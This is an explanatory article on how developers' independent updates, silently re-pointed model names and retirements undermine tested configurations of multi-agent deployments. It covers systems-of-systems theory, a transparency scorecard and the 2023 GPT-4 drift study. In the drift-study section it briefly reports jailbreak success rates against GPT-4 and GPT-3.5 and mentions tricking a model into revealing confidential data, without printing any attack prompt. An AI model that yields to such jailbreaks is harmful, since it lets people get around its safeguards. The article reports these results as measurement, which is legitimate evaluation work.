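# Independent Model Updates and the Loss of Validated Configurations in Multi-Agent Deployments

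## Multi-agent deployments whose models belong to different developers

A multi-agent deployment is a group of AI agents that an organisation, the deployer, has connected to carry out a piece of work together. The deployer is responsible for what the agents do, but they often run on models from several developers, each of which retrains, replaces or withdraws its model on its own schedule. The deployer tested the group with particular versions of those models, so once a developer changes one, the test results are for a system that is no longer running. Those results may then provide less assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. For a deployment that pays bills, the property might be that it never pays the same bill twice.

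### Agents, rented models and configurations

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent as "an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions", often to reach a given goal. The agents discussed here run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce text. Ordinary software supplies the model's instructions (the prompt), connects it to tools such as a database or a payment system, and carries out the actions it selects. Two agents can share a model but differ in everything else, and an agent's model can change while its software stays the same.

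Few deployers train the models they use. Most rent access through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model on computers the developer controls and receive answers. Because the deployer never holds the model, it cannot inspect it for changes or keep a copy of the version it tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to that model fail after the retirement date (*Model deprecations*). In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic cites the cost and complexity of keeping past models publicly available as its reasons for retiring them. Ordinary customers who would rather stay on the old version have no say in the date.

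Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, so a deployer can alternatively run one of these models on its own machines. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial control, notes that providers version their cloud models but may still change them without notice, while a model on the premises changes when the operator updates it. The operator gains this stability but has to provide hardware and staff, and has to choose among models with published weights, which exclude many of the strongest.

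A configuration is the exact set of model versions, prompts, tools, settings and connections that makes up a deployment at one time. It is validated once the deployer has tested it as a whole and judged the results acceptable for a stated use. Testing each agent alone is not enough, because the behaviour of the whole also depends on how the agents share resources and coordinate. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of an agent system.

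The "stated use" matters just as much. According to *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026), a configuration change can make an agent fail in cases where it used to succeed and succeed in others where it used to fail, so the deployer needs to know whether the resulting agent meets the requirements of its deployment. A developer may truthfully announce a model that is better in general but leaves a particular customer worse off.

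### An invoice deployment

For example, a company might use three agents to process invoices that its suppliers send as scans and emails. The first agent runs on a model from developer A and extracts the supplier, bank account, amount and due date from each invoice. The second runs on a model from developer B and checks those data against the purchase order and the delivery record. The third runs on a model from developer C and authorises payment up to a limit the company has set. The company wrote the prompts and the connecting software, but it owns none of the three models.

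Each agent and its model form one part of the deployment. Suppose that in March the company ran two thousand old invoices, whose correct outcomes it already knew, through the whole chain and found few enough errors to let the agents handle real money. Its validated configuration consists of the March versions of the models from A, B and C, with the March prompts, limits and connections. In June developer A replaces its model. The company has changed nothing, and the models from B and C are the same. The March test showed that B's model catches the mistakes A's old model made, but not whether it catches the new model's mistakes.

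Some commercial products combine models from different developers. In Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, a GPT model from OpenAI writes a report and a Claude model from Anthropic then gives it a second pass, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) reports that the share of enterprises running three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (International Business Times, 2026) cites figures from the software vendor F5 that put the average organisation at seven models, with 52% of organisations chaining or orchestrating several. Neither source gives the number of deployments like the invoice company's, since a firm can run seven models that never interact and a chain can consist of one developer's models only, but the figures make it unlikely that such deployments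 are rare.

Better evidence exists on how closely an application comes to depend on one particular model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, 36% said it took more than a month, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. These figures don't measure the work an update requires, since a developer's update to its own model will often be a smaller change than a swap. However, the companies in the survey knew they were changing the model, while a company that relies on another developer's model may not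 know when it has been updated.

### Systems of systems

Engineers were building larger systems out of other people's systems long before language models, including air defence networks and the Internet. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) uses two criteria to distinguish these from ordinary large systems. The first is operational independence: each component can still do something useful for its own customers if the whole is taken apart. The second is managerial independence: the components do run separately, and their owners manage them at least partly for purposes other than those of the whole. A network of radars, missile batteries and command posts with no single authority over them meets both criteria, but a missile does not, because nobody has a use for its motor or sensor alone. Neither size nor the distance between components matters, since an air defence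 system can fit on one warship.

A's model meets both criteria. If the invoice company shut down its deployment tomorrow, the model would keep serving A's other customers, and A sets the model's prices, training runs and retirement dates for its business as a whole. The invoice company manages the rest of the extraction agent, including the prompt, which it wrote and can leave unchanged for years. The deployer therefore manages only part of each constituent, which the words "at least in part" allow for.

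A model developer keeps the model and runs it for each request, so its later decisions affect deployments that are already in use. This distinguishes these deployments from ordinary products made with parts from independent suppliers, such as lawnmowers, which are not considered systems of systems. Once a lawnmower manufacturer has received an engine, the supplier's later decisions do not change that engine.

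Maier gave two criteria for a system of systems, but many accounts list five characteristics. Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, credited his 1998 paper with a list that adds geographic distribution, emergent behaviour (the whole does things that no component does) and evolutionary development (the system of systems is "never fully formed or complete"). They would use the name wherever all or a majority of the five are present. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, is inconsistent about whether the five are criteria. Its short note on Maier's paper, *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, describes them as "characteristics of, or criteria for" the class, whereas its *Systems of Systems (SoS)* denies that they are criteria and uses the two kinds of independence to decide what belongs to the class.

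The second reading is correct for the 1998 paper, where Maier wrote that such systems are "commonly, though not always" distributed and evolutionary, and rejected geographic distribution as a test. The longer list may come from an earlier version of the paper, from 1996; *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* attributes it to that version.

Under the majority rule, evolution is one of five features, and a system may lack it. Managerial independence explains why it happens. Developers A, B and C each change their model when a better one is ready, when the old one costs too much to run, or when their staff find a fault. They don't consult each other, and nobody has authority over all three, so nobody can keep two models fixed while the third changes. The configuration changes whenever any model does, so the rates add up. If the developers make *a*, *b* and *c* changes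 a year, on different dates, a configuration lasts on average 1/(*a* + *b* + *c*) of a year. If each made four changes a year (an invented figure), each model would stay the same for an average of three months, but the configuration would last only one month. Adding a fourth model on the same schedule would reduce that to about three weeks.

Owners who are free to change their systems are also free to leave them alone, so independence leads to change only if owners have reasons to make it. Model developers plainly do, in a market where, as Marshall put it, a new best model arrives every few months. Defence engineers had seen the same thing in systems that changed more slowly. Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) warned in *Understanding the Current State of US Defense Systems of Systems* that the performance of the whole was likely to change even if nobody had acted at that level. According to SEBoK,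 independent changes can also make the whole behave unpredictably, even when engineers understand each constituent well.

### Four types, and where AI deployments fall

How much an organisation can do about this depends on its authority over the constituents. Maier distinguished three types of system of systems on that basis: directed, collaborative and virtual. Dahmann and Baldwin, drawing on eighteen defence programmes and offices, found examples of all three types in US defence, but directed systems were relatively rare, and the typical case fitted none of the three. The whole had a manager and a budget, like a directed system, but the constituents had also kept their own. They called this fourth type "acknowledged".

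| Type | The whole | The constituents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Central managers set its purposes and run it | Could work alone, but normally serve the central purpose | An air defence network under one command |
| Acknowledged | Has objectives, a manager and funds | Keep their own objectives, managers and funds | Existing military systems joined to provide a new capability |
| Collaborative | Has agreed purposes, but no one can compel | Take part more or less voluntarily | The Internet |
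| Virtual | Has no central management and no agreed purpose | Follow common standards or not, as they choose | The World Wide Web |

A company whose agents all run on models it trained itself has a directed system, or just a system if the agents have no use outside that one job. Its managers can forbid an update until the tests are done. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that anyone has such authority, since management "is always a process of negotiation and agreement". He has a point, because a model team that serves ten of the company's products may well update a model for the sake of the other nine. Still, that team and the system's managers have a common superior who can settle the matter, while A, B and C do not.

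The invoice company, which combines rented models, has an acknowledged system. Dahmann and Baldwin described its position almost exactly in discussing commercial services, where the owners of a broadly useful service keep the decisions about its development and "are not likely to agree to limit themselves to one specific customer". The fit is poor in one respect, because SEBoK's definition says that changes in an acknowledged system rest on cooperative agreements between the whole and its constituents, and the invoice company has only the developers' general terms and perhaps a notice period. Even in Sommerville's "coalitions", which have no formal governance, the managers know of each other, want the whole to work, and might agree to give several months' notice of a change to an interface. Developer A may not know that the invoice deployment exists, so a system that looks acknowledged to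 the deployer looks close to virtual to the developers.

Agents that meet on an open network form a virtual system. For example, when a supplier's billing agent sends a demand for payment to a customer's payment agent, each firm manages its own agent and no one manages the pair. If many firms set up a body to agree on rules for such transactions, the system would become collaborative, as the Internet is through its standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force. But without a deployer of the whole system, it is hard to say who would have validated a configuration in the first place.

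### Less control than the designer believes

Maier warned that designers who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one "have less control over purpose and operation than they may believe". His example was a battle management system shared by several military services, where command procedures that secure cooperation within one service may not secure it between services. He thought it a more basic error to treat a system of systems as one ordinary system. Designers who believe they control all of it remove spare capacity and fallback arrangements to save money, and then the owner of one part does something they had assumed it would not do. He cited the International Space Station, then in development, which seemed to him to fall between an ordinary system and a system of systems. The rest of the station could not fly without one Russian component, and the organisation in charge of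 the whole had little influence over whether the Russian agency delivered it on time, or at all. The partners carried this risk, but the station did fly. Maier also admitted that his principles rest on looking back at finished systems, because nobody builds the same complex system twice to compare methods.

As a remedy, he proposed a principle from civil construction, taken from the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin. A building should be able to support itself at many stages of construction, and a complex system likewise develops faster if it has stable intermediate forms, meaning partial versions that work and are worth running. It follows that the designer should be able to remove any component and still have a system that serves its purpose. Air defence networks, for example, can fall back through several modes, down to a lone gunner with binoculars.

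For the invoice company, an intermediate form would be a version of the deployment with one model removed. Without C's model, the agents prepare payments and a person releases them. Without B's, a clerk checks what A's model extracted. The company would also have to test these arrangements and keep people who know the work. Maier acknowledged that a system of systems always costs more than an equivalent single system, because its parts duplicate one another's abilities. This is a drawback for a company that bought the agents to replace its clerks.

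His other main advice was to concentrate on the interfaces, since they may be all that the designer of the whole system controls. This advice applies less well here. The company can fix the format in which the first agent passes on an amount and a date, and its software can reject anything that breaks the format, but this check won't catch a wrong amount in the right format. The fallback versions protect against that kind of error only if the company knows when to switch to them. It may not know, because a developer can change a model without changing the name the company's software uses to call it.

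## How a model changes while its name stays the same

Every request the invoice company's software sends to developer A includes a model name, and A decides which model that name refers to. Some names are aliases, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time. Others identify snapshots, which are versions the developer has promised not to change. Engineers call using a snapshot's name instead of an alias "pinning". Pinning protects the company from the most obvious kind of change, but there are several others.

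### What a provider can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes after release into three layers. At the model layer, a provider can replace the weights with new ones from further training. It can also quantize the weights, which means storing each one with fewer bits. The model needs less memory as a result, but the rounding can alter some answers.

The system layer consists of what the provider puts around the weights, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's own), the classifiers that screen requests and answers for safety, the tools, the amount of computing the model may use on a request, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and model swaps mid-conversation. By contrast, a developer that re-points an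 alias can leave both the old and the new model unchanged and change only which one the name refers to.

Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider has not disclosed it with a named version and an effective date. A new safety classifier can therefore be a silent update even if the provider does not change the model's weights.

Three system-layer changes from the spring of 2026 show how much can happen above the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent, to these changes, which also reached the Agent SDK, a kit with which customers build agents of their own:

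- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. It wanted to shorten delays, and it restored the old default on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept working while forgetting why it had taken its earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
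- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

The API was not affected, so an invoice agent built on the SDK could have changed its behaviour in early April while the same model, called directly, would have behaved as before. Anthropic explained the new effort setting to Claude Code users in the product, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the faults that users reported. Anthropic released the fixes in numbered versions of the agent software, so a deployer that wants to know its configuration has to record the version number as well as the model's name.

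### Same name, same artefact, same outputs

When people call two models the same, they may mean that both answer to the same name. They may mean that both are the same artefact, that is, the same weights stored at the same precision. Or they may mean that the answers come from the same distribution. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can read one smudged invoice correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon without anybody having changed anything. What can stay fixed is the probability of each answer. If *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the service returns answer *y* to input *x* at time *t*, the service has the same distribution in June as in March when

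*P*_June(*y* | *x*) = *P*_March(*y* | *x*)

for every answer *y* and every input *x* that matters to the deployer.

The invoice company's assurance depends on this equation. Its two thousand test invoices were a sample from the March distribution, and the results apply to June only if the distribution is the same or close enough. The company cannot see the distribution directly, so it infers the artefact from the name and the outputs from the artefact, and either inference can fail.

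The same model can produce different outputs depending on how it is run. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company put a single model, V3.1, behind two names in August 2025. Under `deepseek-chat` the model answered immediately, while under `deepseek-reasoner` it reasoned at length first. The two would probably not make the same mistakes.

In that case the customer chose the mode, but Anthropic's customers had no such choice in the summer of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. A separate bug affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between 26 August and 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company released no new version of these models, and it denied ever lowering quality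 on purpose, because of demand or for any other reason.

Pinning would not have helped. Anthropic lists only one dated snapshot of Sonnet 4, so customers who pinned it ran the same risk as those who used the alias. The faults also lasted no more than about a month, so a company that tested its deployment in July and again in October would have found nothing wrong. It would have had no test results from the weeks when a faulty service handled some of its invoices.

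### Names that moved

When the first inference, from name to artefact, fails, the failure is easier to document because developers often announce the change. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months. In DeepSeek's log, the first is V2-0517, dated 17 May 2024, and the tenth is V3.2, dated 1 December 2025. The releases in between included two versions of V2.5 and several of V3. One model lasted five months, from March to August 2025, and another lasted a week that September.

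The changes were mostly improvements by DeepSeek's own measurements, and some would have mattered to a company that processes invoices. V2-0517 raised the share of answers in valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, from 78% to 85% on an internal test. V3.1-Terminus mixed Chinese and English less often. But such changes can disrupt a deployment that had adapted to the old behaviour, and a log entry that lists a model as "upgraded" does not guarantee better results on a particular company's invoices.

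DeepSeek gave each of these updates a version and a date, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. Customers could learn about them from the log, but mostly after DeepSeek had made the upgrades. In April 2026 DeepSeek reassigned the name again, to V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)*, a third-party reference page, records that requests using the name stopped working that day.

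The newer names contain version numbers, but the models behind them have still changed. `deepseek-v4-flash` pointed to a preview model in April 2026 and to a retrained one from 31 July. On 10 September DeepSeek retired the retrained model and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash. A deployer that never edited its software would have used three models in under five months.

A date in the name can mislead in the same way. In April 2025 Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, which looks like a snapshot. According to Google's change log for its Gemini API, the name pointed to a newer preview from 6 May and to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro from 26 June. That model was a preview, but Google gives only a slightly stronger assurance for models it calls stable. In its list of models, as of July 2026, Google advises most production applications to use a specific stable model because these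 "usually don't change", and gives `gemini-3.5-flash` as an example. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated that model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It did the same that day to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks.

Google publishes a table that matches aliases to versions on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The copy from May 2026 lists `gemini-2.0-flash` as an alias for `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, but lists `gemini-2.5-pro` as an alias for itself. A deployer cannot tell from the name `gemini-2.5-pro` whether it has pinned a version or asked for whichever one is current.

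Anthropic makes a firmer promise for its recent models. From the 4.6 generation on, a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to one fixed snapshot even though it has no date, and Anthropic "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". An improved version gets a new name. Earlier models also had aliases that were switched to each new snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and in 2025 Anthropic advised customers to use the dated names in production. The current promise covers configuration as well as weights, but customers have no way to check either.

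### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To measure how much an outsider can check, Abraham and Bucknall chose nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each had a public API, at least one published safety document, and models large enough that the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI plausibly apply. They also chose seven hosts, companies that serve models from at least three developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

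One rater scored the developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and related matters, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The maximum was 37 points, or less for developers without a chatbot, because two of the questions did not apply to them. Hosts were scored on four separate questions. The scoring rules were fixed in advance, and each score was linked to a passage from the evidence. When every developer scored zero on a question, the result was accepted only after a search for counterexamples.

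The developers averaged 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Cohere scored 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because it was one of the developers with a lower maximum score. The totals combine quite different things, so the individual counts are more useful.

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
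| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a name that a deployer can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that a safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider match a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
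| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot runs | 0 of 7 |

Most developers evaluate their models and publish the results, but they don't connect the results to the model versions customers call through the API. OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 covers systems named `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while its API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report linking those systems to the dated snapshot, so a deployer that has pinned the snapshot cannot be sure which of the published figures apply to it.

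Anthropic is the only developer that identifies the snapshot it evaluated, and it earned only partial credit. It states in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations used the final released version, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

The zero for matching a served model to its evaluation reflects a demanding standard. Abraham and Bucknall wanted proof that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API are the ones that were evaluated, but the model name an API returns is only the provider's assertion. An outsider who is willing to trust Anthropic can match most of the Opus 4.7 results to the model on sale. That may be enough for a company choosing a supplier, as it is with most goods, but not for an auditor who has to check whether the supplier's statements are true.

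Replicate comes closest to offering such proof. It identifies each model version by a content hash, a string computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so a deployer that wrote down the hash in March can request the same version in June and, according to Abraham and Bucknall, verify that the artefact is identical bit for bit. They take this as evidence that fixed, checkable versions are feasible and that other companies just don't offer them. A customer still has to trust that Replicate's machines run the file with that hash, and the hash can't show whether the distribution of outputs stays the same if something around the model changes.

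The scores for hosts obscure this difference. Six of the seven, including Replicate and AWS Bedrock, got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it serves each model. It runs OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b` in MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Abraham and Bucknall describe this as a divergence between the two hosts, but the precisions may be the same, and a deployer that moves from one host to the other can't tell whether the precision has changed.

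The scorecard's main weakness is that it rests on one person's judgement. A co-author later checked whether the evidence supported each score, but no second rater scored the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study. A low score shows only that a company disclosed little, and Abraham and Bucknall do not infer misconduct from it. They did not measure how much any model's answers had changed.

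They also read the developers' terms of service and judged that six of the nine restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms forbid it outright. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025. These five clauses seem unlikely to stop a company from testing its own invoice agents, since it isn't competing with anyone's model. They are a bigger obstacle to independent researchers, whose results a small deployer might otherwise rely on.

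### Retirement

Even a snapshot that never changes eventually becomes unavailable. As of November 2026, OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although these models are not obviously specialised variants. GPT-5 got the full six months. Variants that customers have trained themselves become unavailable at the same time as the underlying model.

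Anthropic guarantees less notice, 60 days, but also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. It gives little more notice than it guarantees. For example, on 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. It emails customers who use the model through its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

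On Vertex AI, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and closes the model to new users a month before that date. On the Gemini API, it promises two weeks' notice by email before changing the version behind a "latest" alias.

How a provider handles requests after a model's retirement date matters as much to a deployer as the advance notice. Requests to a retired model typically fail on Vertex AI, as they do at Anthropic. On the Gemini API, Google has instead begun to redirect such requests to a successor. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's announcement of 2 November 2026 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December, with different prices and several incompatible changes to the interface. In September Google had written that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain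 available "until further notice".

If developer A's service returns an error, the invoice company's payments stop and somebody finds out why. If A instead passes the request to a successor model, the payments continue, but the company is running a configuration it has never tested. Many customers will prefer to be switched to the successor, and they are probably right for a chatbot that recommends recipes, but an error is safer for agents that release money.

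Different hosts can also retire the same model on different dates, because each host that operates a model decides how long to keep it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's Command R of March 2024 stayed on Bedrock for eleven months after Cohere retired it. On Google Cloud, the retirement date for a Claude model depends on whether the customer uses the version managed by Anthropic or the one managed by Google. A deployer could gain time by moving to a host that keeps the model longer, but the move also changes the configuration. For instance, Azure applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not.

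Developers have reasonable grounds for changing and withdrawing models. They withdraw old models partly because newer ones are more capable and, they believe, safer. Old models also take up computers that could run new ones. Anthropic cites capacity as its reason for retiring models, and Google cited it when it closed the 2.5 models to new users. OpenAI mentioned reliability and a simpler choice of models in an email to customers, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*. Some changes are repairs, and a developer that discovers a way to trick its model into revealing confidential data should not leave the fault in place for the sake of customers who tested that version.

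Customers as a group have some influence over when models are retired, but a single invoice company can't count on getting an extension. DeepSeek kept V4 Pro running beyond 14 September 2026 in response to demand, and Google postponed one image model's retirement by more than five months, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

### What pinning secures

When a deployer pins a snapshot, the developer promises to keep the artefact the same until a date it will announce in advance. This rules out changes like the ten to `deepseek-chat`, and it lets the deployer test a new version and choose when to move to it within the notice period. How much the promise covers depends on the developer. Anthropic's includes the model's configuration, while Google's is qualified by "usually", which allows almost any change.

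Pinning does not prevent faults like those of August 2025, or changes to filters and other software that the developer regards as separate from the model. It also does not cover the other parts of the service that the deployer rents. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for prompts that customers had stored on its servers, and for the tool in which some had built their tests. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, which deployers had used to make answers less random, so tests that depended on it must be redesigned.

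In a deployment with several models, pinning also makes changes less frequent but does not end them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier bears the date 29 September 2025, retired on 30 November 2026, after fourteen months. Suppose the invoice company pins three snapshots on the day of their release, each lasts fourteen months, and the retirements fall at even intervals. The company must then replace a model a little more often than every five months. That is much less frequent than the monthly change in the earlier example, but each replacement is likely to be larger because it skips all the versions in between. A 60-day notice may also leave little time to prepare. If a replacement takes over a month of engineering, as many of the swaps in Marshall's survey did, less than half of the notice period is left for retesting the three agents together.

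## Measured differences in behaviour between model versions

A company that has to replace a pinned snapshot, or that calls a model through an alias, needs to know how differently two versions of the model can behave. In an early and widely reported measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, but the dispute over the results is still a good guide to reading newer measurements.

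### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots, so Chen and colleagues could send them identical prompts. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep random variation low and scored the models on eight tasks. The two arithmetic tasks were deciding whether a number was prime and counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1 (13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 becomes 1 + 0 = 1). The table gives some of the results in per cent.

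| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Happy numbers, correct count | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak, answered | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
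| The same code with other text removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, so GPT-4's lower June figures in the two rows about sensitive questions are safety improvements. GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion poll questions (97.6% in March, 22.1% in June) and did slightly worse on a medical licensing exam. Both models gained two points on visual puzzles.

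The results do not show whether either model got better or worse overall. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether they were improving. The choice of tasks also affects the results. Chen and colleagues wanted to show that large changes occur on simple tasks. They mention another project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5%.

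### The dispute over prime numbers

The change reported in the news was much larger than the one in the table. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The researchers had used 500 different numbers, but Fortune (2023) reported that the results came from asking repeatedly about one number, 17077.

A more serious problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, was that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that the number was prime, and the June version that it was composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They judged that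 all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful" at the task.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own in the revision, and the measured fall in accuracy became 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes, which average to 51.1%, as one would expect from a model that nearly always answers "composite". If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means it got about 70% of the composites right. That is much better than Narayanan and Kapoor's test would suggest, probably because the two teams chose different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version could recognise those as composite, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

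The mix of numbers determines even the direction of the change. If *p* is the share of primes in the test, these figures give

March accuracy = 0.976*p* + 0.704(1 − *p*)

June accuracy = 0.024*p* + 0.998(1 − *p*)

and the June version comes out ahead whenever *p* is below about 0.24. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the June version would have scored about 89% and the March version about 73%, even though the June version did little more than answer "no". A company whose test invoices contain too many of one kind can be misled in the same way about an update.

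Narayanan and Kapoor also objected more broadly that a change in behaviour does not show a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an update. Developers then shape its behaviour through regular fine-tuning, which is cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. One would therefore expect capabilities to stay much the same between March and June while behaviour varied, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

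The arithmetic results partly support them. The prompts asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers to the prime questions averaged 638 characters. The June version's answers averaged about four characters, enough for only a "No". Chen and colleagues also ran both tasks without asking for steps. On happy numbers, the March version scored 27.0% without the request and 83.6% with it, while the June version scored 32.0% and 35.2%. The two versions did about equally badly when neither wrote out its working, so most of the fall came from the June version's failure to follow the instruction. Nobody ruled out that a different prompt could have restored the old performance. In slides for a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability.

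Calling the March version's reasoning a pretence seems to go too far as a general description. It fits the model's response for 19,997, where, without doing any division, the model listed the primes it should try as divisors and declared that none of them worked. But a gain of 56.6 points on happy numbers is hard to explain unless the written steps contributed to the model's answers on that task.

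Whether or not capability declined, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changed behaviour can hurt users just as much as lost capability, because a prompt that works takes effort to find and may stop working after an update. If only the behaviour of the invoice company's extraction agent has changed, a new prompt may be enough to repair it, but invoices the agent has already misread will still need correcting.

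### How better code failed more tests

The programming task shows how an update can improve the substance of a model's answers and still break the software that uses them. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, told them to return only code, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%. In June the model had begun to put a line of three backquotes before and after its code, which makes chat windows display it in a neat box. This helps a human reader, but the backquotes are not valid Python, so the judge rejected the whole answer.

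Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the paper for counting extra text in GPT-4's output against the model without checking whether the code itself was right. The revision removed the extra text and checked the code, and found that GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A programmer who copied code out of the chat window would therefore have found the June model better, even though most of its code would have failed in a company's software that ran the output directly.

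Smaller differences can do the same damage. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets. The March version complied 99.5% of the time, but the June version complied only 0.5% of the time because it capitalised the first letter. Software that checks for an exact match with `[yes]` would have rejected nearly all of the June version's answers, although a programmer could quickly fix this by making the comparison ignore capitals.

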